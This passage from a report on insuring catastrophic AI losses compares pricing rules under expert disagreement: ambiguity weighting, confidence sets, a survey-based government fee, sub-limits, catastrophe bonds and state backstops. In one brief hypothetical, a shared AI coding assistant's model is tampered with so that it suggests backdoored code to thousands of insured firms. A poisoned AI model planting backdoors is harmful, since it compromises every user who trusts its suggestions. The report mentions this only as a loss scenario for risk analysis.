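This result depends partly on treating α = 0.5 as neutral when the models are not symmetric. One Florida model was far more pessimistic than the rest, and at α = 0.5 the rule gives the most pessimistic model half the weight, however unusual it is. Without that model, the α = 0.5 premium falls to $10.07 billion, slightly below the $10.11 billion from severity blending. Frequency blending still gives only $9.3 billion. In Dominica, the most pessimistic assumption was that the homes had no protection against wind. The blended premium would exceed the α = 0.5 premium only if this assumption had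 more than 28% of the weight under severity blending, or more than 69% under frequency blending.

There is no direct evidence on which α real insurers use. Dietz and his colleague suggest that an insurer calculate premiums for several values of α and decide which it finds reasonable. They consider values from 0.5 to 1 plausible for an insurer that dislikes ambiguity. This procedure makes the choice of α visible to managers and regulators, but an insurer could also decide what it wants to charge and then pick the α that produces that premium.

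### Bradley's objection and his confidence rule

If removing one model can lower a Florida premium by more than $1 billion, someone has to decide which models to include. The philosopher Richard Bradley argues in *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain* (2024) that existing rules for decisions under ambiguity take the set of models as given, although its size largely determines the answer. Including every defensible model can make the premium too high for the policy to sell, while including only a few favoured models hides the uncertainty.

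Many modelling firms avoid the problem of disagreement between models by averaging their results, giving more weight to models that would have predicted past events well. Bradley objects that averaging makes sense only when the models rest on similar assumptions, which catastrophe models often do not. The historical records are also too short to rank the models reliably. The standard database of hurricanes striking the American Atlantic coast has about 300 storms, of which only a third were major. Different scoring methods can also favour different models. Even after each firm averages its models, insurers may receive conflicting results from different firms.

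His alternative starts with a small set of probabilities that the evidence supports best, surrounded by larger sets that warrant more confidence. For example, scientists might have low confidence that the chance of a flood is exactly 25%, but medium confidence that it is between 20% and 30%. The insurer decides how much confidence it needs, usually more when more is at stake, and uses the smallest set that provides it. It must hold enough capital to keep the chance of ruin below 1 in 200 under every probability in that set. It then calculates a premium from each probability and charges the highest.

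In Bradley's approach, scientists rank the evidence and the insurer decides how cautious to be, which divides responsibility more clearly than a single α does. Better evidence can then lower a premium by narrowing the range the insurer has to consider, even if no one's best estimate changes.

No agreed ranking of this kind exists for AI losses, and seed questions could do little to produce one for such small probabilities. An insurer might end up choosing both its confidence level and the experts who supposedly provide it.

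### The capital calculation for five experts

These rules give very different prices when applied to the five AI experts, whose probabilities are 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. Suppose the insurer's only business is one $100 million policy. It needs enough capital to cover a 1-in-200-year loss, and capital costs 10% a year. For Bradley's rule, suppose the evidence best supports the middle expert, and the insurer adds the experts on either side as it requires more confidence.

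| Rule | Capital | Annual premium |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities first | None | $0.22 million |
| Average the five capital requirements | $20 million | $2.2 million |
| α = 0.5, average of highest and lowest capital | $50 million | $5.2 million |
| α = 0.5, average of highest and lowest probability | $100 million | $10.2 million |
| α = 1 | $100 million | $10.2 million |
| Bradley's rule, middle expert only | None | $0.01 million |
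| Bradley's rule, middle three experts | None | $0.1 million |
| Bradley's rule, all five experts | $100 million | $11 million |

Averaging the probabilities gives 0.22%, which is below the 0.5% chance of ruin that the standard allows. The insurer can therefore meet the standard without holding any capital for this policy, although it could not pay if the loss occurred. Its premium is just the expected loss of $222,000. It would also hold no capital at α = 0, so averaging the opinions leads to the same capital as relying on the least worried expert.

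The most worried expert puts the probability of the loss at 1%, which is above the allowed 0.5%, so she would require the full $100 million in capital. The other four would require none. Averaging the highest and lowest amounts gives $50 million. At a 10% cost of capital, this costs $5 million, and adding the expected loss brings the premium to $5.2 million. With α = 1, the capital is the full $100 million, which costs $10 million and brings the premium to $10.2 million, or about 46 times the expected loss.

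The original rule of Dietz and Walker gives a premium of $10.2 million even at α = 0.5, twice what the other version gives, because it averages the probabilities. Halfway between 1% and 0.0001% is 0.50005%, just above the limit, so the insurer needs the full $100 million. At α = 0.4999, the average would be just below the limit and the insurer would need nothing.

When Bradley's rule includes all five experts, it gives a slightly higher figure than α = 1 because it also uses the most worried expert's expected loss of $1 million. The insurer charges $100,000 if it accepts the confidence that the middle three experts provide, and 110 times as much if it wants enough confidence to require all five.

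The $10 million capital cost comes from the size of the loss as well as the disagreement. If all five experts agreed on 1%, the insurer would need the same capital and charge $11 million. If they all agreed on 0.22%, it would need no capital. Disagreement adds to the price because it leaves the insurer unsure whether the probability of a loss is above the 1-in-200 limit.

### Why a small change in opinion can add $10 million

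For a policy that pays either nothing or $100 million, the required capital jumps from zero to $100 million when the probability of a payout passes 0.5%. The premium rises from $0.49 million at a probability of 0.49% to $10.51 million at 0.51%, a more than 20-fold increase. The experts cannot distinguish between these two probabilities.

Performance weights can push the pooled probability across this threshold. Suppose the most worried expert has 48% of the weight and the other four share the rest equally. The pooled probability is then 0.494% and the premium is $0.49 million. Raising her weight to 49% raises the probability to 0.504% and the premium to $10.5 million. Different seed questions could easily change her weight by more than one percentage point.

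The α rule is also sensitive to who is on the panel. If the most worried expert leaves, the highest remaining probability is 0.1%, so no value of α requires any capital. At α = 1, the premium falls from $10.2 million to about $28,000. Adding an expert with a moderate opinion would barely change the premium.

Under a stricter standard, where the insurer has to survive a 1-in-500-year loss, the threshold falls to 0.2%, slightly below the pooled probability. An insurer that averages the probabilities first now needs the full $100 million, and its premium rises from $0.22 million to $10.2 million. In the Florida tests, a 1-in-500 standard also raised every premium, but the increase was gradual because hurricane losses vary continuously.

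An insurer can avoid the jump by using expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst years. This measure counts losses beyond the 1-in-200 point, which the simpler standard ignores. The five-expert policy pays $100 million in 0.22% of years and nothing in the others, so its average loss over the worst 0.5% of years is 0.22/0.5 × $100 million, or about $44 million. That gives a premium of $4.7 million. Swiss insurance rules use the worst 1% of years, which would give about $22 million of capital and a premium of $2.4 million.

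With expected shortfall, a slightly higher probability leads to slightly more capital, so small errors in the probability matter less. But expected shortfall does not resolve the disagreement between experts. At the 0.5% level, an insurer that used only the most worried expert's probability would still need $100 million, while one that used the middle expert's would need $2 million.

### What changes when the insurer has other policies

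Most insurers have more than one policy, and if most of their other losses are unrelated to AI, they can use much of the same capital to cover both the AI policy and the others. Suppose an insurer's existing losses follow a bell curve, with an average of $500 million a year and a standard deviation of $200 million. It already holds about $1 billion to cover a 1-in-200-year loss. To add the AI policy, it needs about $0.4 million more capital if it averages the experts' probabilities, or about $1.9 million more if it uses the most worried expert's probability.

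The capital requirement is small because the AI loss and a very bad year for the rest of the business would rarely happen together. The table compares this insurer with two others. One sells only the AI policy, and the other sells 1,000 such policies to companies whose systems fail independently but at the same disputed rate. The figure for α = 0.5 is the average of the highest and lowest capital.

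| Premium per policy | Average probabilities first | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI policy and nothing else | $220,000 | $5.2 million | $10.2 million |
| One AI policy in a large unrelated portfolio | $270,000 | $320,000 | $410,000 |
| 1,000 AI policies with separate failures | $390,000 | $320,000 | $410,000 |

Once the insurer has 1,000 policies, the disagreement affects its capital and premium even if it averages the probabilities. If everyone knew that the failure rate was 0.22%, the insurer would need capital for seven losses and would charge about $290,000 a policy. Because there is a 20% chance that the true rate is 1%, it needs capital for 17 losses, which raises the premium to $390,000.

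Blending is now more cautious than α = 0.5, the opposite of the results for Florida and Dominica. The least worried expert would require no capital for the 1,000 policies, and α = 0.5 gives her half the weight, which cuts the requirement sharply. Averaging the highest and lowest probabilities, as Dietz and Walker originally proposed, gives about $400,000. Whether a rule looks cautious therefore depends on the portfolio as well as the experts.

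If one failure would hit all 1,000 policyholders at once, the premium per policy returns to the figure in the first row. Silent AI cover in an insurer's ordinary policies could also expose it to the same failure. Dietz and Walker show that, for an insurer that dislikes ambiguity, the charge on a new policy can rise when the existing portfolio is ambiguous in the same way. An insurer should check for this shared exposure before treating its other business as unrelated.

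### Competition and less cautious insurers

An insurer can pass a disputed risk to a reinsurer that worries less about the dispute. In one of Bradley's examples, an insurer considers three possible loss curves and would need $7 million of extra capital to keep a layer of risk. A reinsurer that trusts one of the more optimistic curves would need only $5 million. If capital costs 10% a year, transferring the layer saves $200,000 a year, which the two companies can share.

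The possible saving is much larger with the five-expert policy. An insurer with α = 1 and no other business would want $10.2 million, while one that averaged the probabilities could accept little more than $0.22 million. The policy is therefore likely to go to the insurer least worried about the risk, which may have better information or a more diverse portfolio, or may have overlooked the danger.

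Bradley notes that individual insurers usually have to accept the market price and that they use their own formula to decide how much cover to sell. *Agent-based Modeling and Simulation of Ambiguity in Catastrophe Insurance Markets* (Bi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) simulates such a market, with six insurers competing for 50 years. The insurers used the α rule, and their catastrophe models could differ by a factor of ten. Premiums and capital were highest and bankruptcies were rarest when all six used α = 1, while premiums were lowest and more insurers failed when all six used α = 0.

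When the insurers could change α each year in response to their rivals, premiums settled between the levels for α = 0 and α = 0.5. Bi and colleagues conclude that no insurer could keep α at 1 in a competitive market, because others would undercut it. Insurers usually became more cautious after catastrophes. Insurers went bankrupt less often in a version modelled on Lloyd's of London, where several insurers share each risk.

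The simulated customers mostly bought the cheapest cover, whereas real customers may also care whether their insurer could pay claims. The simulation produced a catastrophe every few years, which regularly showed which insurers held too little capital. If large AI losses are as rare as most of the five experts think, an insurer with too little capital could undercut its rivals for decades.

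## Elicited fees and limits set without a probability

If competition keeps premiums too low for the largest AI losses, a government could set the price. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposed setting it by surveying experts, including people at the companies that would pay. The reinsurer Gen Re argued in August 2026 that insurers should control the most extreme losses through policy wording rather than rely on a price for them. Trout's plan depends on experts' probabilities, while Gen Re's calculation needs only premiums, limits and the number of policyholders.

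### A government fee based on a survey

Trout's programme would be compulsory for developers that train models with more than a set amount of effective compute (the number of calculations, adjusted for better algorithms). A developer would pay a fee for each training run, and the government would cover its liability for disasters too large for private insurers. A government agency would estimate the harm each disaster would do and take the probabilities from the survey. For example, a 0.1% chance of a $100 billion disaster would add $100 million to the fee. The agency would repeat the survey regularly, perhaps once a year, and keep the fee scale fixed between surveys.

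Trout likens the fee to a Pigouvian tax, which charges people for the harm their activity may do to others. Because the fee is meant to change what developers do before a disaster, it could cover human extinction, which adds nothing to a private insurer's pure premium. The agency would first have to put a value on extinction, and that value could affect the fee as much as the probability would.

Trout expects a survey to be cheaper than relying on government inspections. Developers could also report how risky they think a model is without revealing the private information behind that judgment. But the survey would depend on their honesty, and nobody could check whether their answers were true.

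### How the Bayesian Truth Serum works

Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum instead of testing experts on seed questions. Prelec designed the method in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (2004) for questions whose true answers may be unknowable. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of the group will choose each option. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted. In an example from *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013), an answer chosen by 50% of people earns a high score if the group predicted 25% and a low one if the group predicted 75%.

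The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose 100 experts say whether the risk from a training run is "high" or "low". They all begin by thinking that the evidence is equally likely to be worrying or reassuring, and that 60% of them will privately conclude "high" if it is worrying and 20% if it is reassuring. Each expert then studies part of the evidence.

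An expert who concludes "high" now gives a probability of 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 75% that the evidence is worrying. She predicts that 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50% of the group will say "high". By the same reasoning, an expert who concludes "low" predicts 33%. The information score for an answer is

ln(actual share ÷ predicted share),

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. This is different from the information score in Cooke's model, which measures how narrow an expert's ranges are. If the evidence is in fact worrying and everyone is honest, the results are as follows.

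| Answer | Actual share | Predicted share | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 42.5% | +0.34 |
| Low | 40% | 56.1% | −0.34 |

The experts do not know in advance whether the evidence is worrying, so each has to consider both cases. An expert who has privately concluded "high" expects to score 0.11 if she says "high" and −0.19 if she says "low". One who has concluded "low" expects 0.05 if she says "low" and −0.28 if she says "high". Both expect a higher score from answering honestly, even if they expect to be in the minority.

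Each expert also gets a prediction score, which is zero if her predictions match the actual shares and negative otherwise. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) defines her total score as the prediction score plus α times the information score, where the organiser chooses α.

The scores reward honesty, not accuracy, so if all 100 experts relied on the same mistaken theory, they could answer honestly and still set the wrong fee. According to MIT's *Bayesian truth serum*, researchers have applied the method to chess, medical diagnosis and political forecasting, where someone can often check the answers later. Trout says the available studies agree with the theory but that the method needs more testing.

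*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes that the serum works only when people choose from fixed categories, so the survey would have to offer probability bands. Within a band such as 0.1% to 1%, the fee could vary tenfold. The agency would also need a pooling rule. For the five experts whose probabilities ran from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000,000, linear pooling gave a pure premium about 22 times as high as log-odds pooling, and perfectly honest answers would not have changed that ratio.

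### When honest answers stop paying

An expert has reason to be honest only if she expects most of the others to be honest too. Suppose 60 of the 100 experts privately conclude "high", but 24 of those 60 work for developers and say "low". If nobody's predictions account for this, "high" gets 36% of the answers, below the predicted 42.5%. An honest expert who says "high" then scores −0.17, while anyone who says "low" scores 0.13. An expert who expects this does better to say "low" whatever she believes. Trout's remedy is to ensure that the vast majority of respondents are independent experts with no conflict of interest.

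People can also coordinate their lies. If everyone in the example said the opposite of what they believed, and reversed their predictions to match, their scores would stay the same. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* warns of dishonest arrangements like this that pay at least as much as honesty. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) credits Prelec with proving that truth-telling gives the highest expected information score of any equilibrium, but a group can still agree on a lie that scores equally well. A complete reversal is unlikely to happen by accident, and collusion among a small group of developers who all want lower fees is a more realistic danger.

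*Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025) studies collusion in peer prediction, a related method that scores people by comparing their answers. Honesty remains stable against small coalitions but fails once a coalition exceeds a size that depends on the scoring rule and participants' initial beliefs. Trout would fine developers heavily for colluding and reward whistleblowers.

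Trout would also bar participants from surveying other experts just before the government does. If everyone already knew that 60% would say "high", the predicted and actual shares would match, and both answers would have an information score of zero. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which uses the serum to train language models, lists such public information among the conditions that reduce the reward for honesty. Trout's ban may not be enough, because the Forecasting Research Institute and others already publish what experts think about AI catastrophe.

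The proof that experts do best by answering honestly also assumes a large group of people who start with the same beliefs and differ only in the evidence they have seen. The assumption of shared starting beliefs is doubtful for AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues brought together concerned and sceptical forecasters, who discussed the same arguments at length and remained far apart, which suggests that they started from different beliefs.

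### Letting developers help set their own fees

A developer has a reason to understate the risk. Suppose the agency counts "high" as a probability of 1% and "low" as 0.01%, then averages the 100 answers. If 60 experts say "high", the average is 0.604%, and the fee for a $100 billion disaster is $604 million. One developer could reduce its own fee by $9.9 million by changing its answer from "high" to "low".

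Trout's first remedy is to pay much more for high scores. In the example, a developer that privately concludes "high" expects to score about 0.30 points more by reporting it than by lying. The agency would have to pay about $33 million a point to offset the saving from lying. If it used the same rate for everyone and set α at 1, each honest expert who said "low" would owe about $16 million if the evidence turned out to be worrying. Few academics would join that panel without a large guaranteed payment.

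Excluding each developer's answer from the calculation of its own fee would be much cheaper. A developer would then gain nothing directly by understating the risk, although all developers could still save money by agreeing to lower one another's fees. Trout describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer does better by breaking the agreement and letting its competitors pay more. But developers would also have a motive to exaggerate the risk, since an answer that is too high raises only their rivals' fees. The truth serum would have to be strong enough to discourage that as well.

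The independent experts may also have an interest in the outcome. Trout recommends spending some of the fees on safety research. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add more money to projects with many contributors, a scheme called quadratic financing. Some of the best-qualified people for the survey would probably be safety researchers, whose field would receive more money if they estimated a higher risk. The agency could exclude anyone who applied for the grants, but it would lose expertise.

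### Charging for activity without rewarding care

Even a rough fee could be useful if it made developers pay for risks they now impose on others. Economists distinguish the level of an activity, such as how many miles someone drives, from the level of care, such as how cautiously she drives each mile. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers can set rough prices using a company's size and sector, which are easy to check. Such prices could discourage developers from deploying AI too quickly or too widely, even if the insurer could not tell which company was safer.

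How accurate the fee must be depends on how firms respond to it. If the number of training runs falls linearly as the fee rises, any fee above zero and below twice the true expected harm is better for society than no fee. That margin for error is much narrower than the range of expert opinion. If the true probability were 1 in 10,000 and the agency used the five experts' arithmetic mean of 0.22%, the fee would be 22 times the expected harm and could stop training runs that were worth the risk.

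A fee based only on size also gives developers no reason to be careful. The US government charged each nuclear plant an indemnity fee equal to its maximum power output times a fixed multiplier. Trout points out that an operator could lower this fee only by designing a smaller plant. If a $604 million AI fee depended only on compute, a developer that halved the risk by spending $20 million on safeguards would reduce expected harm by $302 million but pay the same fee.

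Trout intended his programme to avoid this, but his sample survey question asks for the likelihood of a disaster from an AI trained with a given amount of compute. The answers would produce a better-informed version of the nuclear fee. To reward care, the agency would also have to ask how much particular safeguards reduce the risk and check which developers use them. Private nuclear insurers do something similar, varying premiums by up to about 40% on the basis of engineering reports, according to Trout and colleagues. An insurer that cannot adjust its price can still require precautions as a condition of cover, as cyber insurers do with multi-factor authentication.

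### Gen Re's case for policy wording

Gen Re doubts that anyone can estimate the probability of the largest AI losses, because there is no record to estimate it from. An analyst can get a figure from a model, but the figure comes from an assumption. Gen Re instead suggests deciding in the contract whether the policy covers such a loss in full, up to a lower limit, or not at all. As a reinsurer, Gen Re benefits when the insurers it covers limit their losses, but anyone can check its arithmetic.

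In its example, an insurer has 10,000 cyber policies, each with a limit of $2 million. Premiums average $15,000 and total $150 million. About 2% of policyholders have an ordinary incident each year, at an average cost of $250,000, so the insurer expects to pay $50 million. It can price these claims from its own records.

Now suppose 4,000 of the policyholders use the same AI coding assistant, and someone tampers with the underlying model so that it suggests code with a backdoor. An attacker could then break into all 4,000 companies' systems at once. The insurer cannot look up how often this happens, but it can calculate the most it would have to pay, which is 4,000 × $2 million = $8 billion, or more than 50 years of premiums.

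Gen Re would add a sub-limit, a lower limit that applies only to one kind of loss. With a sub-limit of $100,000 for losses from a shared software supplier, the insurer would pay at most 4,000 × $100,000 = $400 million.

| Customers affected | Most the insurer pays at $2 million each | Most it pays at $100,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 who use the coding assistant | $8 billion | $400 million |
| All 10,000 | $20 billion | $1 billion |

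The $400 million is about 267% of annual premiums. The backdoor and a normal year's claims together would cost exactly 300% of premiums. Many cyber reinsurance contracts cap the reinsurer's losses at around 300% of the premium it receives, so the losses of an insurer with this sub-limit could fit within such a cap.

To get the $400 million figure, the insurer must know which customers use the coding assistant. If it misses a shared supplier, an event could affect more customers than it expects, but the sub-limit still caps the total at $1 billion, or 667% of premiums. Model wording for cyber policies defines a widespread event as one that affects at least a stated number of outside computer systems. The standard text suggests five, but each insurer can change the number.

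### What a cap leaves unsettled

The insurer still has to charge for the $100,000 of cover. If the five experts' annual probabilities applied to the backdoor and every affected policyholder claimed the full amount, the pure premium per policyholder would be $1,000 using the most worried expert's probability, $10 using the middle expert's and $222 using linear pooling. If the insurer charged $50, it would break even at a probability of 0.05%, even if nobody had stated that figure. If it charged nothing, it would be treating the probability as zero.

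The sub-limit makes the disagreement much less important. With it, the most worried expert's estimate implies $1,000, less than 7% of the average premium. With the full $2 million limit, her estimate would imply $20,000, more than the entire premium. The insurer can therefore badly misjudge the probability without ruining itself or pricing its policies out of the market.

The insurer also has to decide how much capital to hold. If the probability of the backdoor is above 0.5%, the 1-in-200 standard requires the insurer to be able to pay for it. At a 10% cost of capital, holding the full $400 million would cost $40 million a year, or 27% of the premiums. If the probability is lower, the insurer may need no extra capital under the standard. Gen Re's calculation shows how much the insurer could lose, but not whether the probability is above 0.5%.

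If each of the 4,000 companies lost $2 million, they would have to cover the $7.6 billion above the cap themselves or recover it from the coding assistant's developer. Insurers had filed thousands of exclusions for generative AI by mid-2026, according to Bloomberg Law. An exclusion works like a limit of zero and leaves the companies with the whole loss. Trout and colleagues argue that the state then becomes the insurer of last resort, because no government can credibly promise to abandon a vital industry or the victims of a major disaster.

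Policy wording can also fail in court. Trout describes how many insurers believed their business interruption policies excluded pandemics but lost in court after COVID-19. AI exclusions may be even harder to apply because the insurer must show where a fault began. Trout and colleagues suggest that investigators might have to rerun a customer's prompts on the original model, without the customer's software, to find out whether the model or the software caused the fault. That could be impossible if the customer kept no logs.

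Trout also reviewed how insurers priced cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism. He concluded that they did fairly well with risks they had recognised and badly with those they had not thought of. In 2017, for example, the NotPetya cyberattack cost insurers about $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums that year. His finding favours estimating even a very uncertain risk over ignoring it. But Trout acknowledges that exclusions and low limits helped keep cyber insurance profitable, so its record also supports Gen Re's approach.

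### Belief and Plausibility

In another approach, published by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in May 2026, Lohn replaces the single probability with two numbers. Belief measures the strength of the evidence that something will happen. Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence that it will not.

Suppose you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Your Belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because you know of one star. The Plausibility of a star is 4/6, because the three unseen sides might all have stars too. If you had to give a probability, you might say 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen.

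Lohn writes such a judgment as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N) and ignorance (I). For the die, these are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and the probability is C ÷ (C + N).

This gives a different way to read the dispute between the concerned and sceptical forecasters. Lohn uses probabilities of 25% and 0.1% for the two groups, a 250-fold difference. The sceptics' judgment could be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both groups would then have the same Belief in catastrophe, but the sceptics would think they had strong evidence against it, while the concerned group would think almost nothing was known. Nobody asked the forecasters for these numbers, and Lohn expects from their stated arguments that their Beliefs did differ.

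Analysts can also combine several experts' judgments, but the result depends heavily on the method. Lohn imagines two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If each assigns all the remaining weight to no catastrophe, they agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Yager's rule treats this conflict as ignorance, while Dempster's rule removes it and rescales the rest, which makes Belief in catastrophe 0.03 ÷ 0.71 = 0.042.

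| How the analyst reads the experts | Method | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant about the rest | Either rule | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Certain about the rest | Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certain about the rest | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Only 30% reliable | Dempster's | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Only 30% reliable | Yager's | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| Only 30% reliable, same evidence | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

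The same two statements produce Beliefs that differ by a factor of more than ten. Lohn calls this an important shortcoming and adds that some combinations give paradoxical results.

An underwriter could not get a usable price from these numbers. Suppose an expert gave the sceptics' three figures for next year's coding-assistant failure. Multiplying a $100,000 sub-limit by Belief gives a premium of $50, and multiplying it by Plausibility gives about $50,000. The probability formula gives $100 for these figures but $25,000 for the concerned group's, although that expert would be claiming to know almost nothing.

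The figures could still help the underwriter decide what to do next. If an expert reported strong evidence against a loss and little ignorance, the underwriter might reasonably quote a price. If ignorance were close to one, a better choice would be to set a low limit or pay for tests before offering more cover. But Lohn cautions that experts may be no better at judging the strength of their evidence than at judging probabilities, and analysts have less practice at asking them to.

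### Mutuals, catastrophe bonds and state backstops

Commercial insurers are unlikely to offer AI developers all the cover they might need. Insurers told Trout that a few of them might sell a developer up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, at 6% to 10% of the limit each year, but that cover much above $500 million would probably be unavailable. At 10%, a $100 million policy would cost $10 million a year, close to the $10.2 million that an insurer with no other business would charge if it based its price on the estimate of the most worried of the five experts. Trout wants governments to require the leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes, and to bar them from meeting the requirement with cover from their own subsidiaries.

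He expects this to push developers into forming a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. A mutual can correct a premium that was too high by returning the surplus to its members, and one that was too low by asking them for more money. The original estimate therefore matters less than it would to a commercial insurer, as long as the members can still pay after a disaster that might have damaged the whole industry. If five developers each paid $20 million a year and a $2 billion claim arrived in the first year, a mutual without reinsurance would need another $380 million from each of them.

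The members would still need expert judgment to divide the cost, but mainly about which developers were riskier. They would know the technology well. Each would want a smaller share, but it would also help pay for the others' accidents, so it would have good reason to object when a competitor took too many risks. If the developers refused to cooperate, Trout would have the government threaten to make insurers form a joint pool, which he thinks would charge more and probably do less to prevent losses.

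A catastrophe bond raises money for cover from investors, who put up cash in advance, receive a high annual payment, and lose some or all of the cash if a defined disaster occurs. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes such bonds for AI developers. It assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want another four to six times that amount for taking the risk, so developers would pay 10% to 14% of the cover each year. Five developers paying $10 million each could then obtain $350 million to $500 million of cover.

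The 2% expected loss is the proposal's own estimate, not the result of an expert panel. If investors expected to lose only 0.2% and wanted the same multiple of that loss, the same $50 million would buy roughly $3.6 billion to $5 billion of cover. Because the cash is already set aside, nobody has to calculate how much capital would make the promise to pay safe. But the developer and the investors still have to agree on a price. Trout and colleagues note that this requires a costly assessment of the risk, and that developers know far more about the risk than investors do.

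AI Frontiers suggests that if the bonds failed to sell at a plausible price, this would be a sign that the risk was higher than people had assumed. It might also mean that investors disliked ambiguity, did not understand the technology, or feared losing money on the bonds just as their AI shares fell. The proposal acknowledges the last of these problems. For similar reasons, an annual payment of 10% to 14% would not mean that investors put the chance of disaster that high.

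A state backstop doesn't require a probability. The government can promise to pay losses above a certain amount and recover the money through taxes later. Some industry officials have called for the American government to do this for AI liability, according to the October 2026 report in Hindustan Times. But a free guarantee gives developers less reason to be careful. Trout and colleagues describe the federal terrorism programme as a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has had this effect, whereas the nuclear scheme charges fees and has earned the government a modest net revenue.

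A government that wanted to charge for its guarantee could set a flat fee, or base the fee on an expert survey or on the premiums of the private insurers that cover the layers below. It could also give those insurers summary results from classified tests of AI models, which no private evaluator could produce. Trout suggests that prediction markets might help set the government's price but says they need considerable work first. Prediction markets could not price the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to collect on a correct bet.
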